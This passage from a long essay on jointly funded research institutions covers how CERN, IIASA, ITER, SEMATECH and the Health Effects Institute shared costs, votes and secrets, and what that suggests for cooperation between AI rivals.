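Britain would have paid almost 25 times as much as Greece, but the convention gave each member state one vote. A larger share did not bring more control because the scale measured what a country could afford. National income was also a practical basis for payment, because a state could not understate its income as easily as it could understate what the results were worth to it.

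Equal votes meant that the large contributors could be outvoted. The seven smallest contributors together paid 19.44% of the costs, yet they could pass a budget against the five states that paid the rest. Britain, France and West Germany together could not block even a decision that needed two-thirds of the twelve members. The convention protected the large contributors in other ways. It capped their shares, limited the basic programme to two named machines and could not be changed without their consent. They could also leave after seven years, and none of the small states could have replaced their money.

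### Why rivals agreed to share

No European government was willing to pay for a first-rank accelerator alone. Nuclear physics attracted public money after the war because people associated it with bombs and cheap energy, but the same association led to secrecy. Governments that competed for prestige could still share high-energy physics because it benefited from the enthusiasm for nuclear physics without being closely tied to weapons or power stations. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, argues that the founders deliberately avoided military and industrial interests because governments would otherwise have refused.

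Many Europeans at first thought that Rabi was proposing a reactor as well as an accelerator, because he often cited Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that had both. But Krige showed in Physics Today that Rabi had Brookhaven's organisation in mind, because nine rival universities ran it jointly. Rabi's speech also reassured European governments that the United States would not obstruct them. He asked in Paris whether the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, could contribute money, but he obtained none.

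Members also gained different things from CERN. The Allies had restricted German physics since the war and in 1948 had refused scientists in Göttingen permission for a new accelerator, so CERN gave the Germans access to equipment they could not have at home. For France, CERN resembled the plan to put French and German coal and steel under joint control, which its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced a month before Rabi's speech.

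Kowarski attributed CERN's success to a sharply defined and ambitious goal, scientists who helped design the organisation from the start, and a first stage small enough to begin without a full treaty. He had reason to think well of the project's methods because he had helped run it, but the choice of machines supports his view. The smaller accelerator could provide early experiments if the larger one ran into trouble. In 1952 Brookhaven's physicists invented strong focusing, a way of arranging magnets to hold the beam together more tightly. CERN's designers adopted it for the larger machine and raised their target from 10 GeV to between 20 and 30 GeV. They finished the machine in November 1959, before Brookhaven completed its own strong-focusing accelerator.

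Britain avoided a formal commitment to CERN until it could help write the terms. It remained an observer throughout the provisional stage, and in October 1952 a minister told Parliament that the government sympathised with the aims but had "not so far deemed it necessary" to become a formal member (Hansard, 1952). The organisers still let British scientists take part and accepted a British gift towards the costs. Amaldi went to London in December 1952, and the following month Sir Ben Lockspeiser, who headed the government's department for scientific research, took a leading part in the Council's discussions of the convention and of how to divide the costs. He later chaired the finance committee, and Britain ratified the convention in December 1953.

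The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the new organisation in Copenhagen, where he ran a famous institute, and several experts agreed that it should grow out of an existing national centre. Most members preferred a new site that belonged to no one country's scientists. The Council compromised by placing the theoretical group in Copenhagen under Bohr's direction until Geneva had the necessary buildings. This let young theorists start training at once and kept one of Europe's most respected physicists involved in the project.

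### The Council since 1954

Members had equal votes, but they could not all make equal use of the laboratory. In the late 1950s some countries could train people on their own accelerators, while others had no university groups in the field. From the early 1960s CERN trained physicists from the latter countries and lent them instruments, which also gave the laboratory more users, according to Shells and Pebbles. This help came too late to keep Yugoslavia, which left in 1961, the first year the convention allowed it.

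The hardest dispute over money concerned a 300 GeV accelerator, which the planners first intended to build at a second site. Europhysics News (1970) reported that Britain refused to join in 1968, and that six other states agreed only if their costs stayed within the original estimate. The Council cut back the design in 1969, but the members could not agree on a site, and by early 1970 the project seemed deadlocked. It went ahead, with Britain taking part, after the designers proposed building the accelerator beside the existing laboratory.

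Meanwhile, the Council had recommended changes to the convention in 1967, but every member had to accept them, and they entered into force only in January 1971. The amended text, in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), divides the work into programmes that states can join separately, although each must join at least one basic programme. Budgets now need two-thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority. The Council sets the maximum share of each programme's contributions that a state can be required to pay, and any state in that programme can then veto a change to the maximum. A state that gives notice of withdrawal must stay until the end of the following year.

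These rules gave the large payers more protection but could not guarantee that they would keep paying. In the 1980s a shortage of research funds brought Britain close to leaving, as Stevenson reported in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*, but it stayed. Contributions now also count in one of the votes on how much each member pays. According to CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017), the Finance Committee, which advises the Council, could recommend the scale only with the support of two-thirds of the members and of states paying at least 51% of the contributions. The Council itself still needed only two-thirds of the members to approve it. The gap between the largest and smallest payers has widened as CERN has admitted more small countries. For 2026 CERN lists Germany at 20.44%, or about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia at 0.17%, or about 2 million.

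CERN exchanged scientists with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Russia later became an observer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended its observer status, and in November 2024 it let the cooperation agreement with Russia end. The Council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. Schopper's letter in Physics Today described the institute as modelled on CERN. Russia had never been a member of CERN, so the Council did not have to decide whether it could expel a member for going to war. The convention allows expulsion only for failing to fulfil obligations under it, and none of its articles mentions war.

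## IIASA and ITER, research shared by rival powers

Most of CERN's founders were Western European countries on friendly terms, but the United States and the Soviet Union twice started joint research projects while they were rivals. The first became the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded in 1972 and based near Vienna. The second became ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France that seven members are building to test nuclear fusion as a source of energy. ITER's planned start has slipped from 2016 to 2034.

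### Bundy and Gvishiani

IIASA began as a foreign policy initiative. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson was looking for "bridge-building" measures towards the Soviet bloc, and officials suggested an East–West institute for modern management. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that it would undercut the American refusal to recognise East Germany, so Johnson put off announcing it. In December he asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore the idea. McDonald (1998), who worked at the institute, reconstructed the talks from interviews and mostly American documents in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*.

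Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin. After visiting Moscow and four Western capitals in 1967, Bundy circulated a report that left out bridge-building and argued only that the joint research would be worthwhile. The Soviets hoped to learn from American specialists, who led the world in systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to manage large systems such as cities, hospitals and air traffic.

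The talks nearly collapsed over East Germany. In June 1968 Britain hosted a planning meeting at the University of Sussex and invited West Germans but no East Germans. The Soviet, Polish and East German delegations cancelled at the last moment because of a crisis over Berlin. In August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, but by October Gvishiani was in Rome assuring the other negotiators that his government was still interested.

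In December 1968 the negotiators agreed in Vienna that the institute should be non-governmental, with academies of science and similar bodies as its members. This allowed East and West Germans to sit on one council without their governments recognising each other. McDonald added that it kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the talks and gave Gvishiani more freedom. Governments still controlled the process. At a 1970 meeting in London that all four participants called unofficial, each confirmed that he had authority to negotiate for his government. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, provided the American dues through the National Academy of Sciences.

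### The site, the votes and the dues

In 1969 Bundy and Gvishiani agreed on several points during a walk in the woods in the Soviet Union, according to a 1992 talk by Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who became IIASA's first director. The institute would work in English, as Gvishiani himself proposed. An American would direct it, a Soviet would chair its council, and it would be based in Britain.

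Britain dropped out as a possible host after it expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. France then offered the former headquarters of NATO's European command at Fontainebleau, and Austria offered a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. The Soviets liked Vienna because it was neutral, cheap and close. The Americans worried that it would not attract Western scientists. Laxenburg won partly because it cost less and partly because France could exempt the institute from tax only through a treaty, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign for a body with an East German member. The site committee was still divided when it voted in September 1972.

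Twelve organisations founded the institute a month later, at the Royal Society's offices in London. The Soviets had wanted national quotas for staff, but the charter let the director choose the researchers, provided that each member had at least one place for its nominee. In practice, Raiffa at first chose Soviet researchers from lists that Moscow supplied, and could ask for longer lists if nobody suited him.

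The 1971 draft charter required three-quarters of the founding members to support any council decision. With twelve founders, any four could block a decision, and the Soviet bloc had five, so both sides had a veto. Raiffa could recall only one real vote by the council, on the institute's site. The council settled everything else by talking until nobody objected.

The two powers paid equal dues. The Americans promised $2 million a year and were surprised when the Soviets offered to match it in convertible currency. Six smaller members were to pay another $2 million in total, or about $333,000 each. Four more smaller members then joined at the same rate, bringing their number to ten. On these figures, the total rose from $6 million to about $7.3 million, and the two powers' combined share fell from 67% to 55%.

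Bulgaria therefore paid as much as Japan. A scale based on national income, like CERN's, would have been cheaper for the poorer members, but East Germany and Poland preferred a simple and stable rule. East Germany also insisted on paying as much as West Germany, presumably because equal dues implied equal standing. Raiffa later regretted the low starting figure. He had assumed members would raise it once the institute proved successful, but IIASA's founders lost influence and their successors were harder to persuade.

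### Subjects that neither side objected to

Even the name was a compromise. The Soviets objected to "advanced industrialized society" and then to "common problems", so Raiffa suggested "applied systems analysis" because "nobody will know what it means". The founders excluded military and strategic subjects. Raiffa toured the members' capitals, collected their suggestions and chose a range of projects that included something for each member. He favoured long-term questions in energy, ecology and water because governments were less likely to interfere with them. He also set up a group on mathematical methods, which the institute could fall back on if governments did interfere.

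Some civilian subjects were still too sensitive. Gvishiani asked to leave out population, since Soviet officials regarded it as a problem of capitalism. Three years later a Soviet review criticized the omission, and the institute included population in a project on food. In 1974 the council rejected a summer workshop on the economics of deep-sea mining because governments were negotiating the law of the sea.

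IIASA did no confidential work, so spies had little to find there. Japan and the Eastern members wanted to approve publications in advance, but they accepted instead a disclaimer on each publication saying that the views were the authors' own.

The research was good enough to attract leading Western scientists and be useful to governments. From 1986 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe used an IIASA model of acid rain in its negotiations on air pollution. McDonald also judged the bridge-building a success, because researchers from both blocs worked together for 17 years of the Cold War. But he found little evidence that what they learned about each other reached policymakers. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's scientific adviser and one of IIASA's founders, wrote in 1988 that there was little to boast about so far.

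### The American withdrawal

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and replaced bridge-building with pressure on the Soviet Union. His first budget proposal halved the money for the National Science Foundation's international division, which decided to stop paying for IIASA. The division said that other programmes had priority, the Soviets gave too little in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget and also cited national security.

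The complaint about quality is doubtful. The foundation had commissioned outside reviews of IIASA in the 1970s, which led to further support even though they criticised some projects. The security case is harder to judge. In 1981 a British magazine accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, resigned and went home. McDonald reported that people still disagreed over whether the classified record justified the withdrawal or embarrassed American intelligence. Congress rejected the first three reasons but left the security question to the president.

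In March 1982 the National Academy of Sciences told the White House that it had reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay in IIASA. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, refused. He repeated the concerns about Soviet abuse of the institute and added that support would be inappropriate after Poland declared martial law. The academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

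The American seat survived because it did not belong to the government. According to IIASA, its charter opens membership to one professional institution per country, provided it represents the country's scholars and pays its dues. Raiffa and other supporters looked for a replacement, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, took over the seat on 1 January 1983. The Academy raised $1.15 million for that year, 57% of what it owed, with help from foundations and companies. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

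The arrangement protected the institute less well in Britain and the Soviet Union. The Royal Society also left, and another British body was willing to replace it but could not find the money, so British membership ended. The Soviet state, rather than the academy, decided whether to stay. Senior Soviet officials had already decided to leave in 1982, since they saw little reason to pay when the American government did not. Gvishiani persuaded his superior, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and the Soviet Union stayed. American private money and one well-connected official helped IIASA survive these years as much as its charter did.

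The council tolerated the American arrears for years, but other members wanted to pay less too, and it reset the dues for 1987 to match what members were actually paying. In 1989 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences warned Washington that it would give up the seat unless the government restored full dues. By then relations with the Soviet Union had improved, and President George Bush decided that the government would take part again. The academy dates the return of full government funding to 1992. It passed the seat to the National Academies in 2003. IIASA has since listed the National Science Foundation as the American member, so the seat no longer has the same separation from government that saved it in 1982.

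### From the Geneva summit to the ITER agreement

ITER will heat a gas of heavy hydrogen to about 150 million °C, so that nuclei fuse into helium and release energy. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for international work on fusion. Europe and Japan joined the design work, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sponsored. The United States dropped out in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and China, South Korea and India joined before the agreement.

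The choice of a site delayed the project for about a year and a half. Europe offered Cadarache in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported Europe, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan. The members agreed on Cadarache in June 2005. As consolation, Japan received the right to name the first director-general, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), and the partners later let it name the second as well.

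ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris in November 2006. Europe, as host, pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the others pay about 9% each. Under the agreement, the governing Council must decide unanimously on the total budget, the division of costs and the choice of director-general. On most other matters, the members must seek consensus, but if they fail, they can hold a vote weighted by contribution.

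CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, a European Commission news report from the 2006 signing, put the construction cost at €5 billion over ten years. By 2014 the estimate had at least tripled (Science, 2014). The current plan, Baseline 2024, would add about €5 billion more, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, a summary by the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM. The dates for the 2006 plan come from CORDIS, and those for the current plan and most of those for the previous one come from slides by Becoulet of ITER.

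| Plan | First operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full power |
|---|---|---|
| At signing, 2006 | 2016 | Not given |
| Before Baseline 2024 | 2025, a brief low-power test | 2035 |
| Baseline 2024 | 2034, with a more complete machine | 2039 |

ITER dropped the 2025 test partly because it would have meant running a machine with known defects, as Nuclear Engineering International explained. ITER (2024) reported that its Council endorsed the new plan's overall approach in November 2024 and that work was keeping to the new schedule.

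ITER's cost has no simple total, because members contribute mostly in kind and each values its own contribution. In 2014, one office of the US Department of Energy estimated the American share at $3.9 billion and another estimated it at $6.5 billion.

### How payment in kind causes delay

Each member supplies its parts through a domestic agency, which orders them from industry. This arrangement causes trouble, for example with the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber where fusion will take place.

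The members wanted experience for a future fusion industry, so they shared out the manufacturing. The vessel has nine sectors, and the original plan was for Europe to make seven and South Korea two. The two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and allowed different margins of error. According to IFPiLM's *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, they also duplicated costly work such as building mock-ups to check quality. The central ITER Organization then had to fit their sectors together.

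The ITER agreement requires the director-general to ensure the quality of every component. But the domestic agencies place most of the contracts, so he cannot simply withhold payment from a late supplier or give the work to another. The Council can move work between members only if the members concerned agree.

Design changes make this worse. When engineers alter one part, the parts around it may have to change too, and other members may be responsible for those. The ITER Organization has to agree each change with the agencies, which then have to agree it with their suppliers. Since each member owes finished components rather than a fixed sum, it pays for any change that makes its components more expensive, and so has a reason to resist that change even if it would help the project as a whole. According to IFPiLM, the exchanges over the vessel had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

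A late part then holds up members who have delivered on time. If each of the nine sectors had a 90% chance of arriving on schedule, independently of the others, the chance of all nine doing so would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Any large machine has this problem, but a single buyer can move money and staff to whichever part is furthest behind, while ITER's management has to ask a member to do it.

Science reported that agencies that disagree with management sometimes put pressure on it through their countries' delegates to the Council. The agencies had weaknesses too. A consultants' report to the European Parliament, covered in Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013), found that Europe's agency was not fit to operate when it became autonomous in 2007.

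With a cash budget like CERN's, ITER could have ordered the whole vessel from one supplier. That might have saved years, though Becoulet's slides also list quality faults, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans as causes of the delay. In Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, pointed out that CERN's members were all European and followed the same standards. ITER had to agree on standards with suppliers in Korea, India and China. Without the promise of work for their own industries, some members might not have joined.

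### The management assessment of 2013

The ITER agreement requires regular outside assessments of the project's management. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names the other two assessors, a retired Berkeley professor and a former deputy secretary of energy, so all three were Americans. The Council limited the report to a few readers, but its summary leaked and warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

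Madia's team found that ITER's leadership was weak and lacked urgency, and that the project had too many senior managers. Staff nationalities had to reflect the members' contributions, which made it harder to appoint the best people. The project had no realistic schedule. The ITER Organization and the domestic agencies did not treat each other's success as their own. Politics often swayed votes in the Council, which in practice acted only when all its members agreed. The team blamed this for much of the delay and cost.

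The agreement allows weighted votes on many of these matters, but the Council chose to decide by consensus, which was slower. IIASA's council had also relied on consensus, but this did little harm because it was choosing research topics, which could wait. At ITER, a postponed decision could stop construction. Work on the reactor's foundations halted for eight months from June 2013 because of disputes over the design.

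Robert Iotti, who became the Council's chairman in January 2014, admitted that the members had built in inefficiencies "with the full consent of the parties". In February, the Council approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014). The reforms included a new director-general and far fewer senior managers. A 2011 assessment had raised many of the same problems with little effect. The Council may have acted this time because the US Senate was threatening to stop paying. The reforms did not change how work was divided among the domestic agencies, and the schedule slipped again in the following decade.

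### What the rivals risked

| | IIASA at its founding | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Twelve academies and similar bodies | Six states and Euratom |
| Size | 60 to 80 senior scientists planned | A reactor costing many billions of euros |
| Payment | Cash, with equal dues for the two powers | Mostly components made by the members |
| What members share | Published studies and models | A machine, its results and some of the technology |

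Neither superpower risked much at IIASA. The Americans feared spies and the Soviets feared defections, but each paid only about $2 million a year and could leave without losing anything it had built. This made the institute easy to start and almost as easy to leave. ITER's members had far more to lose. By 2014 their factories were making parts that were of little use without the other members' parts, and a member that left would have given up its place in a possible fusion industry. That year Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to cut off American funding, but the United States stayed.

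IIASA shows that hostile powers can keep a small research institute going through a breakdown in relations. It offers little evidence on whether they would share research that affects their power, because the founders left such research out. This limits its value as a precedent for AI rivals such as the United States and China, which have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They could probably publish methods for testing models through a similar institute, but giving each other access to frontier models would be much riskier.

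ITER is evidence that rivals can share commercially valuable technology if each also gets to make it. But fusion was decades away from earning money, and no member had a working fusion power station whose secrets it needed to protect. The ITER agreement also dates from a period of fairly good relations between Russia and the West, so its survival is stronger evidence that rivals can cooperate than its signing. Russia, which was building parts of the ITER machine, remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although CERN ended its cooperation with Russia.

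## SEMATECH and the Health Effects Institute, research paid for by industry

Unlike states, competing companies may break the law if they cooperate too closely on research. Competitors nevertheless jointly funded two American institutions founded in the 1980s, and the federal government roughly matched their money. Chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987 to improve how they manufactured chips. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit founded in 1980, studies how vehicle exhaust and other air pollution harm health. SEMATECH's members directed its research, whereas HEI's founders designed it to keep the companies and the government from influencing the research they paid for.

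### American chip makers lose their lead

In the mid-1970s the United States had about two-thirds of the world market for semiconductor chips and almost all of the market for the machines that make them. William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, gave these figures in an account published by the National Academies. By 1985 Japan had become the largest producer. In every year since 1982, Japanese chip makers had also spent at least 15% more on new plant and equipment than American firms that made chips for sale, according to *A Report to Congress* by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. The Pentagon worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips.

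Many people in both countries credited Japan's rise partly to a government-sponsored programme of the 1970s in which rival companies jointly developed manufacturing technology. American antitrust law discouraged such cooperation, since competitors who plan research together might also agree to fix prices or delay new products. AI companies today have a similar legal worry about joint safety work.

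Congress reduced the risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* explains that the law partially exempted research consortia from antitrust rules if they registered with the government. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) counts more than 575 registered consortia by the end of 1995.

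The chip makers' trade association first hoped to recruit 20 to 30 companies. Tech Monitor reported that it wanted them to contribute $125 million a year if the government promised the same amount for six years. In the end, only fourteen companies joined, and Congress authorised up to $100 million a year, initially for five years. The founding members included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, and smaller chip makers such as Micron and LSI Logic. Together, the fourteen had about 80% of American chip-making capacity.

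### Dues, votes and staff

Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, small companies paid a much larger share of their sales than large ones, as these invented sales figures show.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
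| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

SEMATECH was a non-profit corporation whose charter barred it from making chips for sale. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SEMATECH's members controlled it through their executives, who sat on its board, chose its chief executive and set its research priorities. An association of 138 equipment and materials suppliers also had a vote on the board. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supervised the federal money and sent a non-voting representative.

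Congress had deliberately limited the Pentagon's power to change the programme, but DARPA could still bargain before it released the money. In May 1988 it made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on research outside its own facility. Relations were good after that. A SEMATECH executive told the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor of federal spending, that DARPA had improved the consortium's planning without pushing it towards defence research, according to the office's report *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities*.

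About 220 of the 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from the members. They worked at SEMATECH's facility in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months, then took what they had learned back to their employers. Only American-owned companies could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away the American arm of a Japanese chip maker, though historians disagree on whether it was Hitachi's or NEC's.

### Why members would not share process secrets

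SEMATECH initially planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mostly on a factory where members would develop and demonstrate advanced manufacturing methods together, but the members were reluctant to contribute their best methods. Making a chip took more than a hundred steps, such as coating, baking and etching, and engineers had mastered many of them by trial and error rather than from theory. Two companies could buy the same machine and still differ greatly in their yield, the share of chips that worked, so a company that explained its process to the others would give away much of its advantage.

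Ham and colleagues considered this reluctance the main reason SEMATECH changed direction in its second year. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) gives another reason. In 1989 an internal study found that the members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Orders that low threatened the suppliers' survival, so SEMATECH shifted its money towards helping them. The two explanations are compatible, since members' secrecy made the original programme difficult and the suppliers' decline gave members a problem they could work on without revealing their methods.

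All the members needed better machines, and each could still compete through how it used them. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. GAO thought that with better planning SEMATECH might have built a cheaper facility to test machines individually instead of a whole production line.

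Under the new programme, it was now the suppliers who feared that their designs would leak to rivals. SEMATECH therefore ran most equipment projects at the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property.

The members also had to decide how long to keep the results from everyone else. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers lost sales under this rule, and non-members objected to it. SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991, but members could still buy new machines six to nine months before other companies.

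The members did exchange some information about manufacturing. In one scheme, each company submitted about 50 measures of its performance and received everyone's results without names. CSIS reports that one member learned from these results that it was paying more for electricity than any other, and negotiated a lower price. Members also told the GAO that many of them had been protecting much the same trade secrets.

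Some of SEMATECH's spending on suppliers failed. It put $75 million into GCA, an American company that made machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon, but GCA closed. Joint research could not guarantee that chip makers would buy American machines if foreign ones suited them better.

### Did members spend less on research?

The opening section's argument for a shared institution was that companies spend too little on research whose benefits spread to others. If SEMATECH solved this problem, its members should have spent more on research than they would have alone. But they may have joined to avoid paying separately for the same work, in which case they should have spent less.

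Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested these two explanations in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, using accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies classified as semiconductor firms. They compared how much SEMATECH members and non-members spent on research as a share of sales, before and after SEMATECH began. The sample included only six of the 14 members, because the others were mainly in different businesses or did not appear in the data.

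The simple averages already suggested that members spent less on research than they otherwise would have. Their research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. New companies often spend heavily on research before they have many sales, which could have raised the non-members' average. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression that allowed for each company's age, its lasting differences from other companies, its research spending the year before, and changes that affected the whole industry.

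They estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction was about $300 million that year, or 9% of research spending by all the companies in the sample. Research spending here includes members' dues, so members had cut their own research by more than they paid to SEMATECH.

A simplified version of Irwin and Klenow's model shows how this could happen. Suppose that 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of their sales and the government matches the money. The joint budget then equals 28% of one company's sales. If a dollar of joint research can replace θ dollars of a company's own research, the company can cut its own spending by 28θ% of sales. After it has paid its dues, its total spending falls by

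(28θ − 1)% of sales.

A fall of 1.4% requires a θ of about 0.09. Each company could save this much even if a dollar of joint research replaced only nine cents of its own, because it shared the results of a budget 28 times its dues.

Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. The swap made little difference because the two sets of estimates were similar, but a misplaced decimal point mattered more. In the version that gave every company equal weight, the published fall of 1.04% of sales should have been 0.01%. When larger companies counted for more, the fall was still about 1.5%. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

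Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but with very wide margins of error. The $300 million figure is therefore rough, and the evidence that members saved money is stronger than the evidence of how much they saved.

The two pairs of economists also disagreed about what a saving would mean for public policy. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies need no subsidy to avoid duplicating research, since they profit from doing so. Flamm and Wang answered that cheaper research can lead companies to start projects that were not worthwhile before. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research and $20 million of further work to develop products worth $45 million. Neither will do it alone, because each would lose $5 million. If they share the preliminary research, each spends $35 million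 and gains $10 million. Their combined research spending then rises from nothing to $70 million. A subsidy might be justified if society gained more from such research than the companies did.

It is even harder to say whether SEMATECH saved the American chip industry. CSIS gives it much of the credit, noting that the American share of the world chip market rose from 43% in 1988 to 48% in 1994, while Japan's fell from 46% to 36%. But the dollar had also weakened, the United States had made a trade agreement with Japan in 1986, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery. SEMATECH had originally aimed for world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992, but the GAO expected it only to match Japan in equipment.

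### Complaints, exits and the end of federal funding

The minimum dues kept many small companies out. The GAO interviewed executives of ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said they could not afford $1 million a year. Those ten companies had gained little or nothing from the research, though half of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the industry as a whole at least moderately. Small companies also found it hard to spare their best engineers for a year or more, and would probably have had little influence over the research if they had joined.

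Lower dues might not have solved this. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that companies would have no reason to pay if non-members received similar benefits. The one-year ban on sales to outsiders was one answer to this free-rider problem, but it also limited the good the research could do. The GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to some of the programme.

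LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that it had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. This change had made cooperation easier for most members, but it had removed these companies' reason for joining. Members had to give two years' notice, so the others had some time to adjust the budget.

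*SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (GAO, 1992) reported that the Pentagon also planned to phase out its direct funding, even though the members wanted it to continue. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, but the following year SEMATECH announced that it would give it up. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996.

The remaining companies then paid more than before, which Flamm and Wang regarded as the best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. The higher payments do not show that the public got good value for its money, because companies willing to pay the full cost in 1996 might have been willing to pay more of it earlier.

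CSIS views the end of the subsidy less favourably. It argues that SEMATECH shrank, paid less attention to American needs once it admitted foreign companies, and lacked the money to stay strong. CSIS was arguing for long-term public funding of a new semiconductor centre, and it dates the loss of support to 1993, earlier than other accounts do.

SEMATECH survived by abandoning its founders' aim of helping American companies compete with foreign ones. In the mid-1990s it began working with foreign chip makers on equipment for larger silicon wafers, because the whole industry had to replace its machines and no company wanted to pay for the change alone. By 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, with foreign companies as full members.

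### Pollution research that both sides could believe

The Health Effects Institute arose from a dispute between a regulator and the companies it regulated. In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which set the emission limits, had little reason to trust a manufacturer's finding that its exhaust was harmless, and the manufacturers were just as suspicious of research by their regulator. Each side paid for studies that the other did not accept. *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, a set of the institute's slides on its origins, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science".

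The head of the EPA and the chief executives of the companies discussed an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and HEI began work in 1980. The charter quoted by Watson in *Project History and Organization* authorises HEI to support and evaluate research on "the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles". A broader version, quoted by the EPA in a 2020 grant notice, also covers other environmental pollutants and requires HEI to give its results to the public and interested government agencies.

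The EPA normally pays half of HEI's budget, and the makers and sellers of vehicles and engines (24 companies in 1986 and 28 in 2000) pay the other half. Equal funding means neither side can claim the other has bought the results. The even split would not be enough if the funders also chose the studies, because they could then bargain over which questions to avoid.

HEI therefore has an independent board of directors and two scientific committees. The Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies, which scientists at universities and other institutions carry out. The Review Committee assesses the finished work, and HEI publishes the committee's commentary alongside the researchers' report. The Review Committee plays no part in choosing or overseeing the studies, because scientists who chose a study and followed it for years might be slow to see its faults. Neither the EPA nor the companies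 review the reports before publication. HEI takes no position on what the regulations should be.

HEI was independent, but it started slowly. In June 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, it had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million but had completed only four, so a regulator that needed an answer quickly could not have relied on it.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

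The best test of this design came from two studies that HEI had not commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. It estimated that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for other risks such as smoking. It mainly examined fine particles, which measure less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. A 1995 study used data that the American Cancer Society had collected on 552,138 adults in 154 cities, and found that death rates were 17% higher in the cities with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

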